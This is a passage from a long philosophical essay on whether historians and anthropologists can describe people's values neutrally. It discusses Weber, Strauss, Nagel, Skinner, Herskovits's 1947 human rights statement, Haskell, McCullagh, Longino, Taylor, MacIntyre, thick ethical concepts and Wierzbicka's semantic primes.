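The best-known attack on Weber's distinction came from Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher. In lectures at the University of Chicago, Strauss (1949) called Weber the greatest social scientist of the century but argued that nobody could follow his rule honestly. He asked his audience to imagine a sociologist describing a concentration camp. Under Weber's rule, the sociologist could report the guards' actions and motives but could not use the word "cruelty", because it implies a value judgement. Strauss argued that any reader who was not perfectly stupid would see that the acts were cruel, so the sociologist would be suppressing something he knew. Strauss compared this to a children's game in which a player loses by saying a forbidden word.

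Strauss also argued that Weber broke the rule himself when he discussed the mostly harmful effect of Puritanism on the arts. Strauss thought this effect was interesting only because a genuine religion had damaged genuine art, since nobody would care if a dying superstition had produced trash. He concluded that a scholar needs value judgements to see either the cause or the effect. A scholar could avoid them only by accepting whatever people claimed about themselves, and a military historian would then have to accept a blundering general's opinion of his own campaign.

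The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard reply in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*. He pointed out that "value judgement" has two meanings. A physiologist who says that an animal is anaemic is characterising it, by comparing its blood with a standard. If she adds that anaemia is a bad condition, she is appraising it. She can characterise the animal without appraising it, and might even be pleased if she needed anaemic animals for an experiment. "Cruel" can work in the same way. A sociologist can report that the guards deliberately caused great suffering, that keeping order did not require it, and that some of them enjoyed it. Even a reader who admired the guards could check each part of this report. Nagel admitted that it is often hard to tell which kind of judgement a writer is making, but the distinction can still be real.

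Strauss's example supports this reply. If every reader can see from the plain description that the acts were cruel, it is hard to see what the description has suppressed. But a writer who avoids the word "cruel" and picks the most harrowing facts so that readers will supply it is letting the facts speak for themselves in the way Weber detested. Whether her description is neutral presumably depends on whether she would also report facts that pulled the other way, such as a guard who smuggled in bread.

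Nagel's reply works less well for art and religion, which have no measure like a blood count. Weber could have said that Puritan countries produced fewer composers, or that critics thought less of their music, but both claims are weaker than the one he seems to have wanted to make. Strauss has a point that a strict Weberian must sometimes choose between making an interesting judgement and reporting a duller fact.

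Another of Strauss's examples supports Weber. Strauss said that a sociologist cannot understand prostitution without seeing that it is degrading, which is a value judgement. Some people who sell sex agree with him, and others deny that it is degrading. Strauss treated one side of this dispute as an obvious fact, which is the mistake Weber wanted scholars to avoid.

Strauss's larger charge was that Weber's position leads to nihilism. Weber believed that reason cannot settle conflicts between ultimate values, and he compared these conflicts to a fight to the death between God and the Devil. Strauss inferred that, on this view, reason must treat every preference, however evil, as equally legitimate. *O Max Weber de Leo Strauss* (2023), an article in a Brazilian philosophy journal, replies that Strauss distorted Weber's social science by treating him as a philosopher. But neutral description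 doesn't depend on who is right about this. Hammersley thinks Weber was wrong about the limits of reason and still defends value neutrality.

Strauss conceded that avoiding evaluation is legitimate and indispensable within limits, because "Before one can appraise a thing one must know it." He even complained that Weber had not avoided it enough. Weber had argued that Calvinism helped produce the spirit of capitalism, but he took the essence of Calvinism to be either what historians valued in it or what had the most influence. According to Strauss, Weber never considered that the essence might be what Calvin himself thought essential.

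### Skinner on what an author was doing

The historian Quentin Skinner had little sympathy for Strauss, but he turned a similar demand into a method. *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) argues that historians must recover what an author was doing in writing a text, and must not describe what he did in a way he could not have accepted.

The idea of "doing" something in writing comes from the philosophy of language. In a later chapter, *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, Skinner draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin, who held that understanding a serious utterance requires knowing more than what its words mean. If a policeman tells a skater that the ice is very thin, the skater also needs to understand that this is a warning. A historian cannot hear a dead author's tone of voice, so Skinner recommends working out the author's purpose from the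 conventions of the time, mostly by reading what others were writing on the same subject.

One of his examples in the 1969 essay concerns values. Suppose a historian reads in a Renaissance treatise that a prince must learn how not to be virtuous. She understands every word, but the sentence could support opposite conclusions about what the author's contemporaries valued in public. He was repeating a commonplace if many treatises of the period gave the same cynical advice, but attacking the accepted morality of his day if hardly any did. She can find out which is right by reading the other treatises, without needing an opinion about whether princes should be virtuous.

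One of the usual errors in his field, which Skinner calls "mythologies", is the mythology of doctrines, in which a historian expects every great writer to have a theory on each of the subject's standard topics and assembles one from scattered remarks. In the fourteenth century, Marsilius of Padua made some fairly conventional Aristotelian remarks about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars have argued about whether he held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner objects that this doctrine grew out of an idea that people first discussed about two centuries after Marsilius died, so he can't have meant to contribute to it. The mistake also misrepresents what Marsilius cared about by making him look like an early defender of constitutional liberty.

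Another error is prolepsis, in which a historian describes an action by its later significance as if that had been its point. Critics have called Plato a totalitarian, for example, because they thought his *Republic* resembled or encouraged twentieth-century dictatorships. Skinner remarks in the same essay that John Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate the metaphysics of George Berkeley, who was four years old when Locke's *Essay* appeared. A later philosopher may truthfully say that Locke prepared the way for Berkeley, but that describes Locke's influence, not his aims.

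This method gives historians a way to criticise a description of past values without consulting their own. But Skinner's rule allows many descriptions that an author would have angrily rejected, because it requires only that he could have accepted them. The Kazakh official with the envelope knows the word for a bribe, so the rule lets a historian use it about him. It excludes anachronism but still lets her condemn people in terms that they would have understood. The method also works best for people who wrote a lot and argued with others who did, and the rebels of Saint-Domingue left far less writing.

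### From Boas to Herskovits

Anthropologists developed their own rule for describing living people. Many nineteenth-century anthropologists had ranked societies on an evolutionary scale, with their own at the top, and tied the ranking to theories of race. *Cultural Relativism 2.0* (Brown, 2008) explains that Franz Boas of Columbia University led American anthropology away from this approach. His student Robert Lowie recalled that Boas "unremittingly preached the necessity of seeing the native from within", and that the class soon came to think it naive to judge native customs morally. Lowie later wrote that an anthropologist who bemoaned the depravity of cannibals would be as out of place as a physicist who commented on God's benevolence in a textbook chapter on gravity.

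Withholding judgment is useful in practice. An anthropologist who has decided that people eat their enemies out of depravity already has an explanation, so she is less likely to ask which enemies they eat, when, and what they think it achieves.

Melville Herskovits, another of Boas's students, went further. He held that people judge by experience, which each person interprets through his own enculturation, the process by which a society passes its values on to its young. He concluded that nobody could judge the world's many value systems by the standards of any one of them. Brown reports that anthropologists of this school also felt obliged to tolerate other peoples' traditional practices and to encourage their fellow citizens to do the same.

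Brown treats all of this as a single doctrine, which he calls classical cultural relativism, but its parts seem important to separate. Lowie's rule is about how anthropologists should work. Herskovits added a theory about where moral judgements come from, and his school added a moral demand for tolerance. Weber accepted a very similar rule, but he denied that anyone could derive an ethics from studying how people came by their values. He pointed out that a scholar could explain how Chinese astronomers reached their results without showing that the results were correct. Similarly, an anthropologist who finds out how a society teaches its children to accept slavery has learned nothing about whether outsiders should tolerate it.

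Some anthropologists had doubts at the time. In the 1940s, Ralph Linton argued that all societies share some ethical principles, if these are stated abstractly enough. Critics also noticed that relativists judged Western institutions freely, and Claude Lévi-Strauss wrote that an anthropologist is fated to be a "critic at home and conformist elsewhere". Herskovits defended this by saying that the West had far more power to impose its values on others. That may be a good reason to criticise the West more, but it is a political one, and someone who gives it is no longer suspending judgement.

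### The statement of 1947

Boas had already led the American Anthropological Association into a political dispute. In 1938 its annual conference unanimously approved a resolution he proposed against Nazi race theory. JTA's *Anthropologists Hit Aryan Theory Decry Discrimination* reports that the members declared that "Aryan" and "Semitic" were names for language families, and that anthropology provided no scientific basis for racial discrimination. Boas certainly wanted to damage the Nazis, but both declarations were claims about what the evidence showed, so a strict follower of Weber could have voted for them.

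In 1947 a United Nations commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt was drafting what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and UNESCO was collecting opinions to help it. Herskovits wrote the anthropologists' contribution, the association's statement on human rights. According to *Human rights* (Englund, 2016), he asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of western Europe and America. He wrote that Western talk of freedom had not convinced people who were "denied the right to lead their lives as seems proper to them", and he noted that slave owners had helped to write the earlier American declarations.

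These were largely claims about history, and many supporters of the declaration could have accepted them. But Herskovits also argued that science had found no way of ranking cultures, and that this validated respect for the differences between them. That doesn't follow, because if science can't show that one culture is better than another, it presumably can't show that respecting cultures is better than trying to change them. Herskovits had moved from a rule against judging other peoples to advising the United Nations on how to treat them.

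Two anthropologists, Julian Steward and H. G. Barnett, objected to the statement in the association's journal in 1948. Steward said that it was itself a value judgement. He also criticised Herskovits's suggestion that people might appeal to a society's underlying values against a government that oppressed its citizens or conquered its neighbours. Steward suspected that this was a loophole to exclude Nazi Germany, and thought that it ruined the argument, because anthropologists would then have to say which other practices they refused to tolerate. He mentioned caste in India and racial segregation in the United States. Much like Weber, he concluded that anthropologists were free to defend human rights as individuals, but that a scientific association should not take a position on them. Barnett complained that his colleagues were presenting a moral preference with the authority of science.

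It is also unclear whom Herskovits was speaking for. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says that he wrote in a personal capacity and that people later treated his text as something like an official position. But Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* describes a 1947 letter in which Herskovits told the association's president that he had revised his UNESCO draft so it could go to the United Nations "from the Association". According to the published text, the executive board had submitted it. So he seems to have written at most the first draft in a personal capacity. Englund adds that the association's members never voted on the published text.

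Englund nevertheless thinks critics have been unfair to Herskovits. He points out that Herskovits did not treat cultures as isolated from one another, and that Herskovits criticized colonial rulers for using cultural differences to govern people while overlooking a "hard core of similarities between cultures". Englund also calls the statement prescient, because the new political and military elites of Asia and Africa often refused to accept the declaration as their own. This is a fair point about elites, but it doesn't show what the people they ruled thought.

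Rulers soon used relativism to argue against some rights. Brown reports that Saudi Arabia objected during the drafting that the freedoms to marry and to change one's religion were Western ideas, and that later governments defended violations of rights in similar terms. Nagengast, in *Women, Individual Rights and Cultural Relativity*, argues that despotic states and patriarchs simplified the anthropologists' idea and used it to excuse the abuse of women. Herskovits isn't to blame for every later use of his idea, but feminist anthropologists found a fault in the idea itself. From the 1970s they reported that even in small societies men and women were often in conflict over what each was entitled to. If they were right, classical relativists had partly misdescribed the people they wanted to protect. An anthropologist who suspends judgement about "the values of a culture" still has to decide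 whom to ask, and if she asks only the elders she will probably report the elders' values as everybody's.

The American Anthropological Association eventually reversed its position. In 1999 a majority of its members voted for a declaration that started from the Universal Declaration. It committed the association to an "ethical responsibility to protest and oppose" whenever a society denies people the opportunity to realise their full humanity. The 2020 statement says that members have a duty to "do good" and makes it a professional standard to pursue research that helps dismantle colonial institutions.

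Weber would have liked the openness of the later statements, but not the idea of research in the service of a cause. Hammersley's main worry is that researchers who set out to reach value conclusions are more likely to distort the facts. None of this shows that the original rule was a mistake. Brown himself wants to keep relativism as a rule of thumb that makes anthropologists attend to views that challenge their own beliefs. This is roughly what Lowie learned in Boas's classes, without the theory and the demand for tolerance that others added.

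### What this position has to show

Weber's distinction shows that describing a value and judging it are logically different acts, but not that people can keep the two apart on subjects they care about. To show that they can, his defenders need descriptions of values that people on opposing sides accept as accurate while still disagreeing about what those values are worth.

Some descriptions of this kind are easy to find. A supporter of the Universal Declaration and a Saudi delegate could both have accepted that Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion and called it a Western idea. But historians of values usually want to make more ambitious claims, such as that Saudis of the 1940s cared more about religious unity than about individual choice. A critic of the government might reply that nobody had asked most Saudis, and a supporter might reply that "individual choice"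 is a foreigner's name for abandoning God. Defenders of neutral description have to show that opposing sides can agree even on claims like this one, and that the people described can accept them too, not only those who speak for them. They also have to show that this agreement doesn't depend on using words as thin as "transfer". The linguist Anna Wierzbicka relies on this kind of agreement when she tries to define value words in a vocabulary that she thinks every language shares. So do the anthropologists who code hundreds of societies on the same list of questions.

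## The case that value-laden accounts can still be ranked

Someone can think that Weber asked for the impossible without agreeing with White. She can accept that every account of what people valued contains value judgements and still hold that evidence and criticism show some accounts to be better than others. Many historians probably hold some version of this view. In *Facts or Fictions*, the historian Maza reports wide agreement that historians' political and aesthetic leanings shape what they write, and adds that this leaves a great deal to argue about.

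### Four true sentences

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, gave this position its best-known example, although he used it to make a different point. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he considered how a historian might write that millions of people perished, that they were massacred, or that the population of Europe fell. He concluded that "none of these descriptions of what took place is wholly neutral". He thought that even a detached phrase about Himmler causing people to be asphyxiated has its own moral tone.

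Philosophers of social science often discuss what seems to be a tidier retelling of this passage. It has four sentences about Nazi rule: the country "was depopulated", millions of people "died", millions "were killed", and millions "were massacred". All four are true, but the last is both the most informative and the most evaluative. "Died" usually suggests that nobody killed them, and "killed" leaves out that the deaths were part of an organised campaign. A historian who chose "died" to be neutral would therefore mislead her readers.

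A follower of Weber can reply that the extra information is purely descriptive. The sentence "German officials and their helpers deliberately killed millions of defenceless people in an organised campaign" gives all of it without explicit condemnation. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers doubt that anyone can always separate description from evaluation in a word like "massacred". The third position doesn't depend on whether they are right, because the evidence that the killing was organised makes "massacred" a better description than "died" in either case.

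The example also doesn't show that the more evaluative word is always better. In 1770 British soldiers in Boston fired on a hostile crowd and killed five people. Opponents of British rule called this the Boston Massacre, but a reader learns more from the plainer description.

### Haskell on stating a rival's case

The American historian Thomas Haskell gave the position its slogan in the title of a 1990 essay, "Objectivity Is Not Neutrality". He was reviewing *That Noble Dream* (1988), Peter Novick's history of the ideal of objectivity among American historians. Novick described the objective historian as a neutral judge, and thought the ideal was confused. Haskell was willing to give up the neutral judge. He wrote that his own idea of objectivity "pays no premium for standing in the middle of the road", and he thought it compatible with strong political commitment. His use of the word fits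 some current usage. Crary, in *Objectivity's politics*, finds that people now use it for several different virtues, including lack of prejudice, proper procedure and flexibility of perspective, as well as for value-neutrality.

Haskell wanted historians to be detached, by which he meant having the self-discipline to give up a pleasing interpretation when the evidence is against it, and to "enter sympathetically into the alien and possibly repugnant perspectives of rival thinkers". Historians can test their detachment by trying to state a rival's case in a form the rival would accept. The more alien a belief is, the harder a historian has to work to recover the reasons people had for it, and without that work she may dismiss it as reactionary or ridiculous (U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2013).

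This test is less demanding than a requirement of neutral description. Suppose a pacifist writes a history of duelling. If she says only that duellists were vain fools, she fails. If she says that an officer who refused a challenge could lose his friends and his career, and that many officers thought a life without honour not worth having, a duellist might agree that she has understood him. She can then call duelling barbaric and still pass, even though he will reject that conclusion, because he only has to accept her statement of his own view.

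Haskell thought Novick had passed the test himself, by presenting historians he disagreed with so fairly that his practice undercut his theory. A Books & Culture review of Haskell's essays describes him as defending a moderate historicism against both absolutists such as Strauss, who thought any concession to historicism was fatal to truth, and postmodern writers such as Richard Rorty and Stanley Fish, who took most of his attention.

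The historian David Harlan objected in *The Degradation of American History* (1997) that Haskell's standards do little to help us choose which people from the past deserve our attention, because that choice is moral and aesthetic. He is right, but Haskell could agree, as Weber would have. A more serious problem is that passing the test shows only that a historian has understood her rivals. A good barrister can state the other side's case perfectly and still be wrong about what happened. A good historian can also fail the test if her rival rejects every statement of his view that doesn't concede he is right. The test seems most useful for catching bad accounts, since a historian who cannot describe her opponents' views in a way they would recognise has probably not considered the evidence that persuaded them.

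### Unfair impressions from true statements

White's defenders can say that two rival stories might both consist of true statements, so no document refutes either. The Australian philosopher C. Behan McCullagh addressed this problem in "Bias in Historical Description, Interpretation, and Explanation" (2000). He pointed out that when historians argue with each other, they expect accounts to be fair as well as true. McCullagh calls an account made of true statements unfair if it gives a misleading overall impression of its subject, and biased if the historian prefers this unfair account because it suits her interests.

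He described four common forms of bias, and the cases already discussed illustrate them all. A historian may draw a conclusion that her evidence doesn't support, as one did after overlooking the word "not" in a German industrialist's letter. She may leave out important facts about her subject, as Bernhard did with Stresemann's interest in the Soviet Union. She may use a general description that implies something false, such as "died" for people whom the Nazis killed. Or she may explain an event by some of its causes and omit others that mattered as much, as historians did when they credited French Jacobins with the slaves' revolt in Saint-Domingue.

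Each fault suggests its own check. For the second, a critic can restore the missing facts and see whether the reader's impression changes. A reader of Bernhard who then sees the full papers will change her mind about what Stresemann cared about. Restoring the menus of his official dinners would presumably change nobody's mind. So although every account leaves things out, only some omissions mislead.

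A defender of the no-ranking claim will say that deciding which facts are important is a value judgement, so McCullagh has only moved the problem. But once a writer has announced her subject, it often helps to settle which facts are important. A book on Stresemann's foreign policy ought to reflect where he put his effort, whatever its author thinks of the Soviet Union. A book on his dealings with France could leave the Soviet Union out almost entirely without being unfair. This reply works well for descriptions of what somebody valued. It is much weaker for verdicts, such as whether the end of duelling was a victory or a loss, because restoring omitted facts, however many, need not change a reader's mind.

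McCullagh doubted that detachment was the cure for bias. He thought historians needed a commitment to standards of rational inquiry, which they can have even if they feel strongly about their subject. But he admitted that these standards work better against one historian's personal bias than against the bias of a whole culture, which is harder to detect and correct.

### Longino's conditions for criticism

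The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal recommended that social scientists state their values at the start, so that readers can allow for them. Weber had asked something similar of lecturers. Such a statement helps only with values the writer knows she has. For example, a French historian writing about the French Revolution in 1989 could have declared her republican sympathies, but that would not have warned readers that she would leave out Haiti.

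Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, concluded that researchers need other people to achieve objectivity. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, which may include values. For example, some anthropologists thought that men developed the first tools for hunting, while others thought that women developed them for gathering food. A chipped stone can fit either account, depending on what a researcher already assumes about whose work mattered. A colleague who assumes something else will notice assumptions that the researcher may miss.

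Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, and as a matter of degree. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she gives four conditions:

- The community has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and takes criticism about as seriously as original research.
- Its members change their beliefs over time in response to the criticism.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to, and that critics can also challenge.
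- It grants its members "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that a view doesn't win because its supporters have more power.

The equality is tempered because people differ in what they know. The philosopher Marianne Janack describes a similar tension in ordinary reasoning. Logic teachers tell students that an argument's validity doesn't depend on who offers it, but a speaker's reliability can be important evidence about whether her claim is true. An anthropologist should not dismiss a villager's objection because the villager has no degree, and should probably give it extra weight if it concerns the villager's own marriage.

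These conditions help explain how anthropology improved. When feminist anthropologists reported that men and women in small societies often disagreed about what each was entitled to, they challenged an assumption their colleagues shared. The discipline already had journals that could publish such criticism, but it needed people inclined to make it.

Longino's conditions, however, rank communities directly and their accounts only indirectly. A lone antiquarian may be right about something that a well-run profession gets wrong. Her conditions give readers a reason to trust an account that has survived criticism, but the strength of that reason depends on the quality of the critics.

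### Describing strangers

The historians Haskell and McCullagh discuss mostly argue with people who share their language and most of their standards, but an anthropologist describing magic may share no standards with the magicians. She can describe it in her own terms, as Gellner described the saints of the High Atlas, or she can repeat what the people themselves say, but then she can never report that they are mistaken.

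The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor rejected both options in "Understanding and Ethnocentricity" (1985). He proposed a "language of perspicuous contrast", in which an observer can describe both ways of life as alternative responses to something all human beings face.

James Frazer, a Victorian anthropologist, would have called a rite that farmers perform over their fields a failed attempt at technology. Later scholars often replied that the rite expresses what the farmers feel about the harvest, so it cannot fail. Taylor thought both sides were imposing a modern distinction between controlling the world and expressing an attitude to it. The farmers may never have separated the two, since for them understanding the world and being in tune with it were a single achievement. A better description would be that all people have to get a living from nature and make sense of their place in it,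 and that the farmers do both at once, while modern societies have separated them.

This description also reveals something about the observer, whose distinction between science and ritual becomes one way of arranging things, with its own history and perhaps its own drawbacks. Taylor still allowed for ranking. In an earlier essay, "Rationality", he argued that people who practise magic have reason to notice modern science's success in controlling nature, because they also want the crops to grow. It doesn't follow that a scientific society is better at living in tune with the world.

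Taylor still has to choose what the two ways of life have in common. "Being in tune with the world" sounds more like a European philosopher than a farmer, and another observer might have chosen a different need. But his description is open to correction in a way that Gellner's was not. If the farmers said they performed the rite to provoke a neighboring village, Taylor would have to revise his account.

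He acknowledged that his idea was close to the "fusion of horizons" that the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer described in *Truth and Method* (1960). A horizon, in Gadamer's sense, is everything a person can see from where she stands. She brings assumptions to any text and could not understand anything without them. Gadamer calls these assumptions prejudices, but he does not mean that they are false. She cannot exchange her own horizon for a medieval monk's, but she can treat his text as an answer to a question, ask whether the question is also a real one for her, and let his answer challenge her assumptions. If this goes well, her horizon widens to include what he was talking about, and the understanding she reaches is not wholly hers or his.

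Gadamer explains why a historian's own values may help her understand other people's. Someone who had never cared about her reputation would find it very hard to describe duelling. But he says less about how to tell a good fusion from a bad one. He suggested that the passage of time often helps, because it weakens the prejudices that mislead us. Yet time did little to improve how French histories of the revolution treated Haiti. Jürgen Habermas, a younger German philosopher, objected that force can shape a tradition as well as insight, so people within it may agree because some of them never had the chance to disagree.

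Alasdair MacIntyre offered a more definite test in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He argued that people always reason within some tradition, and that no neutral standard exists for judging between traditions. But a tradition can fail by its own standards when its problems multiply and its usual methods no longer solve them. Its members may then learn a rival tradition's way of thinking almost as a second native language. If they find that the rival can solve these problems and can explain, in terms they recognise, why their own tradition was bound to get stuck, they have reason to admit defeat.

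MacIntyre was comparing whole traditions, but the test also works for some accounts of what people value. The planters of Saint-Domingue needed a new explanation for every escape. The rival view, that slaves wanted freedom, explains the escapes by a common cause. It also explains why the planters kept misjudging their slaves, since their way of life depended on not seeing that slaves wanted freedom. The planters had their own reason to care which view was right, because a planter who mistakenly thought his slaves were contented would expect to be safe.

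An account may win in this sense without persuading anybody. MacIntyre accepted that people can fail to recognise a defeat, and most of Trouillot's planters failed to recognise theirs. He also accepted that two traditions may go on for a long time without either defeating the other. His test will therefore leave many pairs of accounts unranked, but that doesn't show that no pair can be ranked.

### Critics who share a blind spot

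All of these tests rely on critics, who are usually educated people from a few countries who have read the same books. A sceptic can say that these critics rank accounts by the standards of their own culture and will never notice what that culture excludes. For example, planters and a leading opponent of slavery agreed that slaves could not plan a revolt. Each could probably have stated the other's case well enough to pass Haskell's test while still holding that shared belief.

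Longino has the best answer to this. A profession that keeps some people out fails her fourth condition, so she can say its agreement is weak evidence without knowing what it has missed. But someone has to judge whether a community meets her conditions, and that person may share the community's blind spots. In 1950, for example, most anthropologists could have sincerely said their journals were open to criticism.

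The sceptic is right that no group of critics can certify itself, but she relies on a ranking herself. She knows that planters and abolitionists shared a false belief only because later historians had a better account of what the slaves wanted. She is very likely right that present critics have blind spots too. That is a good reason to hold current accounts less confidently and to look for missing critics, but not to think that the planters' account was as good as Trouillot's.

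Widening the membership has drawbacks. Longino's conditions seem to require a hearing for views that most members find repugnant, and historians of the Holocaust could waste their careers replying to deniers. Her requirement of public standards offers some protection, since a critic who forges documents or ignores every answer has broken those standards. But a profession could abuse this defence against people it merely dislikes, and probably no rule would prevent this.

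### People who cannot answer

The dead cannot accept or reject a description, and in practice many living people can't either, including those who never see what an ethnographer wrote about them. For these people, Haskell's test relies on a guess, usually the author's, about what they would have said.

Descendants can help, and they often notice insults that outsiders miss. But they have interests of their own, as the Haitian silence about Sans Souci shows, and they may be as far from their ancestors' values as anyone else. It seems wrong to treat their consent as the consent of the dead.

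A historian can do better by looking for places where the silent people surprised whoever was writing about them. Carlo Ginzburg, later one of White's critics, did this in *The Night Battles* (1966), a study of the *benandanti*, peasants in Friuli in north-eastern Italy whom the Inquisition questioned from the 1570s. The inquisitors expected to hear about devil-worship, but the peasants said that on certain nights they left their bodies and fought witches with stalks of fennel to protect the crops. The inquisitors had no reason to invent a story that didn't fit their theory, so it is good evidence of what the peasants believed they were defending. Over the following decades inquisitors pressed suspects towards the expected story, and some eventually confessed to being witches themselves. These later confessions are much weaker evidence of what the peasants believed, because they match what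 the inquisitors were pressing them to say.

What people risked or gave up is also useful evidence. The rebel leaders of Saint-Domingue risked their lives by making their demands. But they were negotiating, and may have asked for what they thought they could get. Historians know much less about the wishes of the women in the camps or of the slaves who never joined. The surviving evidence is therefore more useful for ruling out accounts than for choosing between those that remain. A historian can say confidently that La Barre was wrong to think the slaves were contented, but she should be far less sure of any detailed description of the life they hoped for.

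## Whether value words can be translated neutrally

People praise and blame one another with words such as "cruel", "honourable" and "fair", so anyone who describes a foreign people's values has to translate such words. The three positions disagree about whether a translator can do this neutrally. The answer depends largely on whether she can separate what a word describes from the judgement it expresses.

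### Description and judgement in one word

Nagel thought a sociologist could replace "cruel" with facts anyone could check. The philosopher John McDowell argued that this won't work for value words in general. The word "Kraut" seems to combine a neutral description, "German", with contempt for Germans. An outsider who learned only the description could apply the word to strangers by looking at their passports. But she could not do the same with "courageous". A soldier who holds a bridge, a clerk who reports her employer and a patient who refuses an operation may all be courageous, though they have nothing obvious in common that she could see or measure. McDowell thought she has to understand why people admire such acts to know whether the next case counts.

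Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, quote McDowell's statement of the argument, in which he concedes that the outsider need not share the community's admiration and needs only to try to make sense of it. Bernard Williams, who gave thick concepts their name in 1985, repeated the argument and saw no reason to believe that every thick word has a purely descriptive equivalent.

Hilary Putnam argued that "cruel" does not simply mean "causes deep suffering". If it did, surgeons who operated before anaesthesia would have been cruel, and most were not. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop her fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel, even if she never feels any obvious pain. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Putnam concluded that people can usefully distinguish facts from values but cannot sort every statement into one class or the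 other. A historian can use "cruelty" in its ordinary sense to explain why a king's subjects rebelled, and a parent can use "cruel" in the same sense to condemn a teacher. Putnam thought that value judgements could be right or wrong, so his argument does not support the claim that values cannot be ranked.

Simon Blackburn took the opposite view, that a thick word joins a description to an attitude and that speakers can detach the attitude. Someone who agrees with him can reply to Williams that the description may exist even though our language has no separate name for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* discusses this possibility using the word "lewd". People who reject traditional sexual morality don't want to condemn anyone just for an overt sexual display, but they could still accept that an act is lewd in a neutral sense. If English has no other word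 for that sense, they can indicate it with scare quotes or a tone of voice.

This reply seems incomplete. A speaker who puts "lewd" in scare quotes usually means something like "what those people call lewd", and so relies on their judgement to pick out the acts. She has reported their usage without finding a description that could replace it. But the difficulty may have little to do with values. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that more general features of language can explain why neutral descriptions seem unable to capture exactly what evaluative words cover. For example, nobody can define furniture exactly by size, shape and material, even though calling something furniture doesn't praise it.

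Elstein and Hurka have a better reply because they accept McDowell's main premise, that nobody can tell exactly what an interesting thick word covers without making, or at least knowing about, some value judgements. They deny that this makes the word impossible to analyse. McDowell assumed that the descriptive part of an analysis must settle every case by itself, but it might settle only some cases and leave the rest to a thin judgement, one made with a word like "good" or "wrong" and no description of what makes things so.

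Elstein and Hurka's clearest example is justice in the distribution of goods. An egalitarian thinks a just distribution is an equal one, and her opponent thinks it gives people what they deserve. If each view were part of what its holder meant by "just", the two would be using different concepts. Elstein and Hurka suggest that both people use "just" to mean, roughly, that a distribution is good because of some feature of how it distributes things. This meaning excludes a generous act towards a stranger, which isn't a distribution. It leaves open which feature makes distributions good, so the two can disagree about justice while using the word in the same sense.

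The thin judgement is part of the description. Courage involves accepting harm for something worth more than the harm. On this analysis, the Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth dying for, whereas a man who lets a robber kill him to save a nickel is foolhardy. Integrity requires sticking to a goal that matters, so a man who kept collecting beer mats while the Nazis took power would not have shown it. Elstein and Hurka treat cruelty similarly. If cruelty means causing something bad out of a desire for it or with indifference to it, the definition covers the ruined talent but not the surgeons.

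### Reporting a word without using it

A historian who uses a definition containing "good" in her own voice is making a value judgment, but she may only want to report what others meant. Elstein and Hurka point out that these tasks require different knowledge. To know which distributions a community calls just, she has to know which features its members think make a distribution good, which is a fact about them. She needs to know which features actually make a distribution good only if she wants to know which distributions are just. A pacifist can therefore report that Spartans called a soldier brave for holding his ground without deciding whether anything was worth his death.

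Williams illustrated the difference with school slang. In his example, only members of a school may properly use its slang name for a building. An outsider can't use the name in her own voice, but she can report that a pupil said his friend was there, and she can go there and find the friend.

Reporting how people use a value word is harder when the case is new. Suppose an anthropologist learns that villagers call a man brave if he risks his life for his cattle. She can't tell from this whether they would say the same of a man who risked his life for a dog. They may admire the first man because cattle are wealth, or because his animals depend on him. To make a sensible guess, she has to imagine why someone might admire him, and she will probably draw on things she admires herself. She can then check her guess by asking the villagers. If they laugh at the idea of dying for a dog, she has learned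 something about them that didn't come from her own values.

McDowell and Williams are therefore probably right that an outsider cannot learn a value word without some idea of its point. She needs some experience of valuing things to report the word well, but she doesn't have to endorse the value it expresses. If the word's speakers are all dead, she can't ask them about the dog and has to look for a text in which somebody mentions one.

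### Definitions in a few dozen words

Even a careful report has to be written in a particular language. If the anthropologist writes that the villagers call the man "brave", readers will read into it whatever English speakers think about bravery. Taylor proposed finding a language in which to contrast the two ways of life. Anna Wierzbicka, a Polish linguist at the Australian National University, tried instead to write definitions using only words that every language has.

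Her system, which she developed with Cliff Goddard and others, is the Natural Semantic Metalanguage. It starts from a list of simple meanings, or "primes", that supposedly cannot be defined in simpler terms. They include "someone", "people", "want", "know", "do", "because", "not", "good" and "bad". An analyst defines a complex word by writing a short text, called an explication, made almost entirely of primes. If every language has the primes and a way to combine them, then anyone can translate the explication exactly into any language, even one with no equivalent for the original word. Griffith University's *Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM)* reports that linguists have applied the method to more than 30 languages.

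Wierzbicka's explication of "fair" is a good test, because she thinks English speakers regularly mistake the word for a universal one. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she first distinguishes it from "just". People can call a king just, but calling him fair sounds odd, while a teacher is more naturally called fair than just. Similarly, rules are fair and laws are just. In her explanation, a king decides things from above his subjects, whereas a teacher does things with her students under rules that apply to them all. "Fair" also doesn't simply mean "equal", because an only child can call his father strict but fair. If the rule is homework before television, the father can't justifiably keep the television off once the boy has done his homework.

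Her explication of "That's not fair" runs to about a dozen lines. In shortened form, the speaker is saying this:

1. People can know that this person did something bad.
2. Other people who hear about it will say the same, because they all think about some things in the same way.
3. They think that when people want to do things with others, they can do some kinds of things and can't do other kinds, because these would be bad for the others.
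4. This person did something of the kind that people can't do.
5. Because of this, other people can say to this person, "you can't do things like this".

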